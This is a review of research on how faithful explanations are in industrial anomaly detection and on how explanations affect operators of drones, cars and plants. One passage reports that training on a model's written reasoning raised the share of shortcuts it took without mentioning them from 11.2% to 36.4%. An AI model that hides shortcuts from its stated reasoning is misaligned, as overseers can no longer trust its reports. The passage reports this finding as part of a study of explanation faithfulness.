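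A more direct test of faithfulness is to replace the data that the explanation highlights with normal data. If the detector's anomaly score barely falls, the highlighted data contributed little to it. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses both kinds of test on software that detects faults from sound. One test compares the highlighted moments with the seconds that people marked as faulty. The other replaces the highlighted moments with the detector's own reconstruction of them as normal sound and measures the effect on the detector's error.

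An explanation read directly from a detector's own structure may not be faithful to the detector. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tested this for Isolation Forest, a common detector that separates unusual data points from the rest by repeated random splits. The splits that isolate a point were used to explain why it is unusual. On artificial data with known causes, these explanations scored 0.498, where a random ranking would score 0.5. Another detector's built-in explanation scored far higher, so engineers have to test each detector's explanation.

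Engineers may also have to repeat the test. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked an unchanged detector as its input data shifted, and concluded that they need to monitor the detector's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations separately. After a plant replaces a pump, its detector could therefore remain accurate while its explanations stop being faithful.

### Scoring a ranked list

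Most explanations of industrial alerts are ranked lists of the sensors and actuators (valves, pumps and other parts that act on the process) that contributed most to the alert. Researchers call this attribution. They score it by where the list places the component they manipulated:

AvgRank = average of (rank of the true component / number of components)

A lower AvgRank is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has 50 components and that the lists for four attacks rank the true component 1st, 3rd, 8th and 40th. Each rank is divided by 50, so AvgRank is (0.02 + 0.06 + 0.16 + 0.80) / 4, or 0.26. A random order would average 0.51.

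A second type of score, top-k accuracy, is the share of attacks for which the true component is among the first k on the list. In this example, top-1 accuracy is 25%, top-5 is 50% and top-10 is 75%. One bad list can dominate AvgRank, which would be 0.08 without the fourth attack. Top-k accuracy doesn't measure how bad the failures are, but it is closer to what matters to an operator with time for only a few checks.

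### Attribution in water and chemical plants

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) made the first broad comparison of attribution methods for industrial control systems. Earlier studies had reported good results from very few attacks. One correctly attributed eight of ten attacks, and another tested only two.

Fung and colleagues used 156 manipulations. Of these, 43 came from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers attacked on purpose, and 24 from WADI, a similar water distribution system. The other 89 came from a simulated chemical plant. The detectors learned from normal operation to predict every reading from the previous 50 time steps, and raised an alert when the total prediction error crossed a threshold. The simplest explanation ranks the components by their individual errors. For three types of neural network, it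 gave these results at the moment of the alert:

| Detector | Manipulations detected | True component ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even the best AvgRank corresponds to about seventh place in a plant with 51 components, such as SWaT. Two statistical detectors that model each reading separately did worse. Such detectors are particularly likely to also attribute the anomaly to other parts of the plant that respond to the manipulated component.

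At the moment of the alert, the more elaborate attribution methods all had a worse AvgRank than the simple error ranking for every neural network. Two of these methods, SHAP and LEMNA, vary the detector's input slightly and fit a simpler model to its responses. The third, saliency maps, calculates how sensitive the detector's error is to each reading.

Much of the problem was the timing of the alerts. In one attack on SWaT, the researchers falsified a chemical sensor's reading, which caused part of the plant to shut down. The detector raised its alert more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had drifted in response and the sensor no longer stood out. Very early alerts were also a problem, because most of the 50 time steps still contained normal data.

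Fung and colleagues then recalculated the explanations from the 50 time steps that began with the attack. LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN and from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU, and LEMNA became the best method for all three networks. With the CNN, it did about as well on attacks the detector had missed (0.106). An engineer searching old records could therefore find a manipulated component even if no alert had sounded.

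A live system can't use this timing, since nobody knows when an attack began. The best practical option combined the error ranking with LEMNA and saliency maps and calculated the list 25 to 50 seconds after the alert. An interface could show the alert at once and mark the explanation as provisional until then, although operators would sometimes see the suspected component change.

The type of component also mattered. With well-timed data, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.034 for actuators with continuous settings and about 0.084 for sensors, but 0.25 to 0.29 for actuators that switch between fixed states, such as a valve that is open or closed. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because the methods treat "open" and "closed" as points on a continuous scale. Small manipulations were also harder to trace than large ones. Public datasets contain mostly large manipulations, so the results may be too optimistic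 for subtle attacks.

### What later studies changed

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) found that results depend heavily on the plant. On SWaT, SHAP ranked the true component first 6% of the time and in the top five 21% of the time. On WADI, it ranked the true component first 71% of the time, though that figure comes from just 14 attacks, each on a single component. A plant owner therefore learns little from a method's score at another plant.

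The paper's own method also considers pairs of components, because a pump and a flow meter may each look normal when their combination is abnormal. For SWaT attacks on several components, it ranked a true component first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP. Those percentages are based on only eight attacks, the ones the detector caught. Across all SWaT attacks, the new method's AvgRank was worse than SHAP's (0.34 against 0.29).

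Other researchers changed how the software divides the anomaly score among the sensor readings. SHAP and related methods use Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose an abnormal flow reading alone raises the score by 4, an abnormal level reading alone raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 8. The flow reading adds 4 if it is counted first and 6 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 5. The level reading's share is 3.

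A detector that examines 51 readings at each of 50 time steps has 2,550 inputs. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) treats all of a sensor's values across those time steps as one input before calculating each sensor's share of the detector's result. This gives the operator a single figure for each sensor and makes the calculation faster.

To find how much a reading contributed to the detector's output, the software has to replace it with a normal value. If a pump is running and the software substitutes a flow reading from when the pump was off, the detector may react to a combination that never occurs in the plant. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the replacement from the three most similar periods of normal operation.

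On SWaT, the top three components picked out by Mishra, Patil and colleagues' method included an average of 54% of those manipulated, compared with 39% for ShaTS and 5.5% for a standard version of SHAP, but the method scored zero on 14 of 36 attacks. The researchers averaged over every window of data during the attacks, while an operator would first see the explanation that comes with the alert, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of Fung and colleagues. Mishra, Patil and colleagues also planted faults in data from a working blast furnace and report that the method consistently found the altered sensors.

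*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports a much higher score: 94.3% accuracy for a model of how each part of a plant affects the others, against 67.8% for the best alternative it tested. But it describes the first SWaT attack as a manipulation of LIT101, a tank's level sensor, and counts LIT101 as the correct answer. Franco de la Peña and colleagues list the target as MV101, the valve that fills that tank. Their method ranked LIT101 first, which is wrong under their label but would be right under the other paper's. Until researchers agree on the labels, a high score may partly reflect which component they chose to call the cause.

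On SWaT, ShaTS and the method of Mishra, Patil and colleagues did much better than standard SHAP, but the method that considers pairs of components did clearly better only when an attack hit several components at once. None of these studies gives operators good reason to rely on the first name on the list, so it is more realistic to use the explanation as a short list of places to check.

### Language models that explain robots and plants

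An attribution method can only rank components that exist. A language model can also invent components and causes.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested two language models on robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are branching plans that determine a robot's next action. Because the plan is explicit, software can work out which conditions caused an action. The models consistently gave some reasons that were not causes. They also took orders of magnitude longer than a method that traces causes through the plan. The comparison favours that method, because its answers come from the same plan used to judge correctness.

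Language models do better on simple factual questions. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), several models answered questions about how the parts of three robot software systems connect. They were right 97.9% of the time, but 297 of the 300 wrong answers were to one category of yes-or-no questions about messages. In that category, 108 of the 132 questions received at least one wrong answer, so an operator who mostly asked such questions would see a much higher error rate than the overall average. Two models also named connections that were not in the system description.

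A language model invents less when it has the right data, but more data is not always better. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) compared explanations of a software agent's behaviour that a language model wrote from different information. The model invented much less when it received the chain of rules that led to the agent's decision. When it received only raw descriptions of the agent's situation, it sometimes invented more than when it received no information about the behaviour. This is probably because a model with no information makes fewer specific statements.

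The same study found no significant correlation between how often a model invented things and how well it predicted the agent's next action. Engineers therefore can't use good predictions as evidence that the explanations are sound.

A stricter approach, which Herbold and colleagues also took, is to give the model only established facts to put into words. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) did this for a process plant, using a database of faults, affected equipment and required actions. An informal check found no invented equipment or faults in the resulting texts, but it could show only that the texts matched the database.

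Retrieving documents is less strict. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that irrelevant or conflicting passages can confuse the model. In *OperAItor* (2026), a system for chemical plants, the model may name only faults from a fixed catalogue, and must list evidence for and against each, along with checks the operator could make. The catalogue prevents the model from inventing faults but not from choosing the wrong one, and a wrong diagnosis can affect which remedies the planner considers.

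The mistake can also be in the operator's question. If she asks why a breaker opened but it is still closed, the model should correct her, and if the data can't settle the question, it should decline to answer. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a set of test questions about electrical power systems, has separate categories for false premises and for declining to answer, as well as for numerical errors, invented network connections and operating limits. False premises are a particular danger with "why not" questions, since an operator may ask why a report has not arrived when it is unread on another screen.

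Some published error rates for language models that detect faults are less informative than they look. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), the small model GPT-4.1-nano caught 99% of faults in its best set-ups, 73% of its fault reports were right, and its overall accuracy was also about 73%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test cases were faulty and that the model reported a fault almost every time. The rule-based method used for comparison had almost identical scores, so matching it doesn't show that the model detects faults well.

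*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy machine signals. With so few tests, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 25%.

People can also check explanations by hand. In *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), six volunteers rated 50 explanations of unusual patterns in graphs without knowing which of two models had written each one. Explanations from the model trained for the task were better supported by the graphs and contained fewer unsupported claims. But an explanation can fit a graph without being the reason the model flagged it. A model's written reasoning can also leave out the real reason. The safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run in which training acted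 directly on a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### From a faithful explanation to a decision

Many of these tests omit the false alerts an operator most needs to catch. Avdalović and colleagues removed false alerts before scoring, and Fung and colleagues scored only real manipulations. When an alert is false, there is no correct component to find, but the software still ranks a component first, and the operator may go and inspect it. Three of the seven people Fung and colleagues surveyed complained about false alerts, which the study describes as leading to "wild goose chases".

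The seven survey respondents, most of whom worked in security, engineering or consulting, also rated how useful imagined, imperfect lists would be, from 1 to 5. When the true component had a 10% chance of being missing, a list of five components scored 4.14 and a list of 20 scored 3.14. Nobody had to act on a list, so the ratings show what people would like to see but not whether it would help them.

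How an explanation affects a decision depends on things that the tests don't measure. If each check takes four minutes and the tank will overflow in ten, an operator can check only the first two components, so a list that ranks the faulty component third won't help her in time. With an hour, the same list would help her a lot. She may also stop at the first component because it looks slightly worn, or take a high rank as proof of a fault.

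A perfect faithfulness score would not rule out these errors. It also would not show that operators catch more false reports, because an accurate account of why the detector mistook a boulder for a person may help one operator see the mistake but convince another that the report is correct.

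## Laboratory experiments on explanations and silent failures

An experiment needs cases where the system is wrong and a comparison group without explanations to show whether explanations help people catch the system's mistakes. Several of the best-known studies lack one or the other.

### Answers to "why" and "why not"

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami published a controlled study with over 200 participants. It tested different types of explanation for context-aware systems, which act on information they gather themselves instead of waiting for commands. Participants saw examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, then took a test of how well they understood the system.

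Participants understood the system better and trusted it more when it explained why it had done something. They understood it less when it explained why it had not done something, although they still performed adequately. One possible reason is that people learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence (the feature-positive effect), and a "why not" answer often names a condition that was not met.

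The result on trust is harder to apply to operators, both because stronger trust helps only if the system is trustworthy and because participants studied examples of the system's behaviour instead of supervising it as it ran. Later experiments, such as the used-car study by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, measured whether people followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice. A version of that test for operators would add other duties that compete for their attention.

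### Reasons that help people reject a wrong suggestion

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with RoboLeader, a program that manages a team of robots for a human supervisor. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, including a drone, on three simulated missions of about half an hour each. Whenever a possible hazard appeared on the route, RoboLeader suggested a detour, which participants had to accept or reject. They also watched the vehicles' cameras for threats and answered questions from a simulated commander.

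RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to each person, and six were wrong. The commander's messages contained all the information needed to catch the errors. For example, the commander might report that a hazard had cleared, which meant the convoy should stay on its original route.

One group of 20 received only the suggestion. Another also received the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The last group received the reason and its age, for example that the report of the bomb was an hour old. A second experiment, with 60 other people, added hazards on the proposed detour to the map. It also gave longer reasons, which covered both routes and showed how RoboLeader had weighed each hazard. These are the average numbers of wrong suggestions that people accepted, out of six:

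| | Suggestion only | With a reason | With a reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Second experiment, with a fuller map | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, giving a reason raised the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected from 46% to 81%. The reason probably helped because it named a hazard, which participants could check against the commander's latest message about it. The groups did not differ detectably in how many right suggestions they rejected, so there was no sign that the gain came from rejecting everything more often.

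The reasons did not detectably harm participants' other work either. People who received them spotted about as many threats on the cameras as those who did not, raised fewer false alarms, and rated their overall workload no higher. This is evidence against the prediction that reading explanations will make operators neglect other tasks, although groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest effect. The simulation also paused while participants decided, so they could read without time pressure.

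Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues had included it to make people more critical of the information, but people who saw it accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw the reason alone. The researchers think the age created ambiguity. Someone told that a report is four hours old still has to decide whether that is too old. The coloured borders that mark stale readings reduce this problem because the software has already applied a limit. In the convoy task, the interface could also have marked a reason as out of date when a newer message contradicted it.

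People rated RoboLeader most trustworthy in the two groups that accepted the most wrong suggestions, and least trustworthy in the group that accepted the fewest. Lower trust was appropriate for a program that was wrong a third of the time, so the reasons it gave seem to have improved calibration by making people more critical. A designer who chose the display that people trusted most would have picked a worse one.

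The first experiment has a weakness as a test of complacency. The experimenters told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so accepting an unnecessary detour may have seemed harmless, and some people may have done it out of caution. The instruction can't explain the difference between the groups, because all of them received it, but it may have raised the number of wrong acceptances in every group.

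In the second experiment, the groups did not differ significantly. The largest change between the experiments was in the groups that received no reasons, whose members accepted an average of 3.25 wrong suggestions with the basic map and 1.00 with the fuller one. Correct rejections also took longer with the fuller map, averaging 10.8 seconds compared with 7.5. Information about the situation may therefore help people reject wrong suggestions as much as an explanation of the software's reasoning does. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so differences between the participants could account for part of the change.

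The fuller map did not produce good decisions overall. The suggestion-only group made 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, while accepting every suggestion would have given 12. The scores imply that this group rejected 83% of wrong suggestions but also 32% of right ones. People could clearly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but their mistaken rejections cancelled most of the gain. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of each error, since an unnecessary detour wastes time, while a mistaken rejection can send the convoy into a hazard.

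### Too much to read at once

The convoy participants dealt with one suggestion at a time, but in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drone study, explanations could arrive from two drones at once. Of the 26 students who tried an early version of the display, 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. The researchers then put a short label beside each drone on the map, showing the event and the drone's response, such as mist and flying lower. A larger box with more detail appeared only if the drone's confidence was below a threshold.

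Seventy-eight crowd workers and seven people experienced with drones took part in a test of the new version. Each crowd worker watched one of five 90-second videos, while the experienced participants watched all five. After a drone explained its behaviour, the video froze and viewers described what was happening. Two of the videos showed one drone detecting a person while another wrongly reported mist. Among the crowd workers, 64% understood both events when the explanations were brief, compared with 48% when they were detailed.

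Detailed explanations also seem to have drawn attention to the wrong event. Of the crowd workers who saw them, 87% understood the false mist report, but only 25% recognised that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking. In a real search, most of them would have missed that a drone was following the missing walker.

The difference between 64% and 48% is weak evidence by itself because it could easily have arisen by chance. If the 78 people were spread evenly over the five videos, about 16 watched each, so roughly ten people understood both events in one group and eight in the other. The participants' comments make the result more plausible, since their most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

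Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting an explanation to four pieces of information, because viewers correctly recalled about four details on average after the video froze. Operators may be able to take in more when the information stays on the screen, and fewer when they are also talking to a ground team.

### False reports and false explanations

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person, and five of the seven experienced viewers accepted the error. Judging by their answers to multiple-choice questions, crowd workers perceived only 23% of that mission's status correctly, compared with 62.5% for another video in which a drone correctly reported mist.

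These results show that people often accepted a false report, but not that the explanation was responsible. The interface gave an explanation in every video, so the study compares an explained true report with an explained false one. Scores would be lower for the false report even if explanations had no effect, because anyone who believed it would get the related questions wrong. The two videos also showed different events, and an object on the ground may be harder to identify from the air than mist is.

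To test the claim, researchers would have to show the same false report to two groups and explain it to only one. If five of seven viewers also accepted the report without an explanation, the explanation would have made no difference. Ideally, two more groups would see a true report, with and without an explanation, to show whether any effect was limited to false reports.

The study suggests why people accepted false reports. When only one drone reported an event, more than 80% of the crowd workers looked at its video or mentioned wanting to. When two drones did, only about 20% said they had viewed both videos. Similarly, with the two brief explanations, all seven experienced viewers confirmed that the person was there, but only two noticed that the other drone's report was wrong. People who have time to check only one report may accept the other by default, whether or not it comes with an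 explanation.

People react very differently when an error is easy to see. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short videos of an automated car in simulated traffic. The car announced what it was doing and why, in speech and on the dashboard. Each person saw nine traffic situations in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. In one situation, the car braked for a pedestrian. It gave the correct explanation in one version, said it was braking for a cyclist in another, and said it was merging right because of a cyclist in the third.

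| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the driving fell sharply, although the car drove lawfully and well in every version. Confidence was about half a point lower when the car announced a wrong action that would have caused a crash than when it announced a harmless one.

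These viewers moved towards disuse, the opposite of automation bias. A remote operator who reacted the same way might take control of a vehicle that was working properly. Whether her distrust would be justified depends on where the explanation comes from. If the software that steers the car really mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, it may predict the person's movements badly, and distrust is reasonable. If the fault lies in a separate program that only writes the explanations, the driving may be fine. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the health of the driving and explanation systems, but warn that these could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

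The results probably differ from those of the drone study because people here could check the explanations more easily. Anyone can see that a pedestrian is not a cyclist, and each viewer also saw a correct version of the same scene, which made the errors stand out. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations, and someone watching four small aerial videos is closer to that situation.

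This experiment also had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether correct explanations raised confidence or wrong ones lowered it. Participants only rated videos and never had to take control. After the experiment, their general trust in automated vehicles had hardly changed, though they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well.

### Failures that raise no alert

In all the experiments described so far, the system sent a message that people could question. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested failures in which the system sent no message. Their 48 participants sat in a moving simulator of a partly automated car, which steers and brakes by itself but relies on the driver to watch the road. Six times, the car failed to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and gave no warning.

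Three groups of 12 had a display projected onto the view ahead, and a fourth had none. One display drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, another drew the path the car planned to follow over the next three to five seconds, and the third showed both. When the car failed, the only sign on the display was a missing box around the hazard, a planned path that ran into it, or both. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

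Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events that the researchers tabulated, or 85%. There should have been 288 events, six failures for each of 48 drivers. The rate across all 288 could be anywhere from 65%, if drivers took over in none of the other 70, to 89%, if they took over in all of them.

Even the lower figure may be too high for ordinary driving. Participants experienced a silent failure in a practice drive and then six more in one session, so they had good reason to watch for the next. The researchers counted a takeover if, before the collision, the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough, and they did not analyse how well people drove afterwards. On average, drivers took control 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in that time, barely more than it needs for an emergency stop on a dry road.

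In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a takeover were about 15 times as high by day as at night, and about nine times as high for hazards in plain view as for hidden ones, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. Drivers cannot learn of a hidden pedestrian from a missing box, because a car that was working perfectly would not have drawn a box there either. The display can reveal the failure only once the pedestrian is in view, when the driver has little time left.

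The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but it did affect how they rated their situation awareness and trust. On a scale up to 7, drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than those with no display. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered the rating by 0.45 points, which resembles the loss from adding detail in the convoy and drone studies. However, the planned path raised average trust by about 16 points compared with no display, and the combined display raised it by about 21, when the average rating was 46.

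Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped drivers take over by making them more aware. They split each display's effect into a part that ran through awareness and a remainder:

effect through awareness = effect of display on awareness × effect of awareness on takeovers

For the boxes, this is 0.840 × 0.512, or 0.43, on the scale that the model uses for the likelihood of a takeover. Adding the remainder gives the estimated total effect of each display:

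| | Through awareness | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The effects through awareness are statistically significant for all three displays, and the rest of each display's effect is not. For the planned path, the two estimates add up to no benefit. This total is very uncertain because each group had only 12 drivers, so showing the path may have helped or harmed takeovers. Even so, a display that raised trust substantially without clearly improving takeovers is a poor choice for a car that fails silently.

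The awareness explanation also depends on how the researchers measured awareness. Drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had taken over. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian might rate her awareness highly because she succeeded. The takeover would then have led to the high rating, rather than greater awareness leading to the takeover. Brain recordings give the ratings some support, since drivers with higher ratings showed more of a pattern associated with visual attention, but the link was weak.

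The higher trust ratings are also ambiguous. Drivers gave them after failures, so they may reflect poorly calibrated trust. But drivers may have been rating the whole journey, including the correct driving between failures, or they could have trusted the display because it accurately showed the path running into the hazard. A better study would measure trust in the display and in the driving separately, and would check whether drivers who saw a planned path looked at the road less.

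Wang and colleagues also say that drivers were more aware but less trusting in the dark, which they call a "night-time vigilance effect". But their results show lower awareness at night, so only the fall in trust and the greater readiness of drivers' muscles support this claim.

In theory, the planned path should be a better warning than the boxes, because a viewer can see a line running into a pedestrian but has to notice that a box is missing. The experiment doesn't settle this, since awareness did not differ significantly between the group that saw only the path and the group that saw only the boxes. Neither display could mark the failure itself, because the software had not detected that it had missed anything.

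### Faster action with less awareness

The formaldehyde-plant adviser built by Mietkiewicz and colleagues does know when something is wrong, because it compares readings that should fit together. In their experiment, 25 of the 48 volunteers used the adviser and 23 worked without it. Both groups had alarms, and the group without the adviser followed step-by-step procedures on a screen. The timing results cover 21 people in each group. The first action in the two nitrogen scenarios was switching the valve from automatic to manual control, and the later action in the first scenario was setting the nitrogen flow to the correct value:

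| | First action, without adviser | First action, with adviser | Later action, without adviser | Later action, with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control valve failure | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Nitrogen supply failure | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Cooling failure | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

Participants with the adviser took the first action much sooner in both nitrogen scenarios. In the valve failure, they took the first action 169 seconds sooner but the later one only 80 seconds sooner, and the 80-second difference was not statistically significant. Neither difference was significant in the cooling failure, which participants could not fix from the control room alone. They had to call for a field operator and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

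The group with the adviser, however, scored lower overall on awareness, which the experimenters measured by asking three questions during each scenario, following the SPAM method. Scores were clearly lower on questions about monitoring the plant and about intervening, but not on those about planning. The groups' self-ratings of awareness on the SART questionnaire did not differ significantly. A study that used only self-ratings would have missed the loss of awareness, which is another reason for caution about the awareness results from the driving simulator.

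Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on the adviser, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but learned more about the plant. That is plausible, but the lower scores need not mean that anyone relied on the adviser inappropriately, because an operator who acts on good advice has less need to study every reading. The adviser's advice led to the right solution in the nitrogen scenarios, and it soon corrected its mistaken first diagnosis of the supply failure.

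The danger would come from a fault that the adviser could not identify, but the experiment did not include one. It therefore can't show whether people with the adviser would reject wrong diagnoses more or less often than people working alone would make them. Adding a scenario with such a fault would test whether the loss of awareness matters when the operator has to take over the diagnosis.

The study also tested the adviser as a whole. The adviser detected the problem, named the fault, recommended an action and often supplied an exact setting. Any of these could have saved time, and an instruction to switch the valve to manual might have worked just as well without a reason. Isolating the effect of the explanation would require a group that received the same instructions without the named fault or its consequences.

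The effect on workload was smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. Ratings of overall workload, mental demand and effort did not differ between the groups. People with the adviser reported less frustration, and their heart rates were somewhat lower, though the statistical evidence for that was borderline.

### Remedies for over-acceptance

One remedy is to show the evidence next to the explanation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang added the relevant video frames to the box that explained a drone's decision, so that viewers could check it without searching the screen. They did not test the frames separately, so their results do not show whether the frames led people to reject more false reports. Some crowd workers looked at the frames instead of the live video. This saves time, but the frame that triggered the detection may be the one in which a rock looks most like a person. Frames from before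 and after the detection, or from another angle, would give the operator a better chance of noticing the mistake.

Evidence works better when it lets people reach their own answer. In the route-planning study by Sukkerd and colleagues, people who could evaluate a rival plan for themselves were better at recognising both good and bad plans. The fuller map in RoboLeader's second experiment also gave people a way to judge a suggestion. In the drone search, the equivalent would be a heat image or a second drone's view of the clearing, since neither depends on the score that produced the report.

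Another remedy is to show details only when the software is unsure, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's redesigned display did. This reduces reading, and brief explanations were associated with better understanding of simultaneous events. But software can be confident and wrong, as it was in the false mist report, which came with a brief explanation. Five of the seven experienced viewers missed that error. Leaving out details when a detector is confident is safe only if tests have shown that it is rarely wrong in those cases.

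Designers can also ask the operator for her own judgement before showing her the system's, so that she examines the evidence while she has no answer to agree with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this measure on 199 people who received AI advice about the nutrition of meals. They also tested making people wait for the advice and giving it only on request. Taken together, the three measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the measures that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy demanding thought.

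A drone operator could look at Drone 2's image and mark whether she sees a person before the interface shows the detector's result. This would take a few seconds per report, which is manageable for a handful of finds but not for 50 false alerts in a row. If the interface only asked her about images the detector had flagged, she could infer the result from being asked. Mixing in some images the detector had rejected would solve this and occasionally let her find a person the detector had missed, but she would have more images to check.

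Asking first is harder when the system is silent, because nothing prompts the question. The interface could ask the operator at intervals which drone has gone longest without a report. The question would be meant to draw her attention to the answer, though that effect is a flaw when researchers are measuring awareness. None of these experiments tried this, and the interruptions could add to her workload.

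## Simulator studies with professional operators, and pooled reviews

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students, crowd workers or other volunteers. Professional operators have knowledge and habits from years of work, which could make an explanation more or less useful to them. They may recognise a false reason that a student would accept, but they may gain nothing from a display that tells them what they would have worked out anyway.

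Tests with professionals often take place in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant and its control room. Operators there must divide their attention between a new display and all the other readings and alarms, whereas in a simpler task the display may be the most useful thing on the screen. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, argue that researchers should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face.

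Professionals are hard to recruit, so these studies tend to be small. Suppose six crews each try two displays, and the researchers count which display each crew does better with. If the displays are equally good, there is a 3% chance that all six crews will do better with the same one, and a 22% chance that at least five will. By the usual 5% standard, only a unanimous result would be statistically significant. Tests that use the size of each crew's improvement can be more sensitive, but a study with six crews can still easily find no significant difference when a display does help.

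Operators in a simulator also expect something to go wrong soon, so they probably watch more closely than they would on a quiet night shift. Sessions last only a few hours, which is too short to show how operators will use a display after a year, when they have learned which parts they can ignore.

### Automated components and automated procedures

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. Two of them covered controllers, automatic programs, interlocks (which block unsafe actions), and other automation that acts on individual parts of the plant. The crews ran the plant themselves and responded when something went wrong.

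The transparent displays in these two experiments showed automatic activity next to the component it affected. Operators could also open dedicated displays to monitor controllers and programs in detail, and they received spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing. This description comes from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022).

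In the remaining experiment, software carried out the plant's procedures during a cold start-up. The crew watched it and stepped in when it was interrupted. With the ordinary displays, they had to work out what the software was doing from the plant's readings. The transparent version added separate displays showing the software's current step, its upcoming and past actions, and any alerts.

| Effect of the transparent displays | Automated components | Automated start-up |
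|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of abnormal plant conditions | Better | Worse |
| Achievement of goals, such as finishing a sequence of steps | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in one experiment, no difference in the other | No difference |

The improvement in awareness came from an experiment in which operators heard no message, a spoken message reporting only which equipment had failed, or one that also gave the reason. Operators rated their awareness higher when they heard the reason than in the other two conditions. In the other component experiment, the messages did not include reasons, and awareness ratings did not improve.

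This is direct evidence that licensed operators value an answer to "why" in a realistic control room. However, they rated their own awareness on the SART questionnaire, and an operator who hears a plausible reason may feel better informed even if it is wrong. The faster responses and better detection are stronger evidence that the displays helped, since they don't depend on how operators judge themselves. But those gains came from the transparent design as a whole, so they don't show how much the spoken reasons contributed.

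In the start-up experiment, operators with the transparent displays noticed fewer abnormal conditions and checked the plant's information less often. The displays' location may partly explain this. An operator looking at a valve can also see information shown beside it, but she has to look away from the plant to read a separate display about the software. The content may also have reassured operators, because a list of completed steps can show that the software is following its procedure even while a pump elsewhere is failing.

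Skraaning and colleagues later cited a 2009 experiment from this research as evidence that making automation visible can overload operators and distract them from core tasks. The start-up experiment's results fit distraction better than overload, because operators did not report higher workload with the extra displays.

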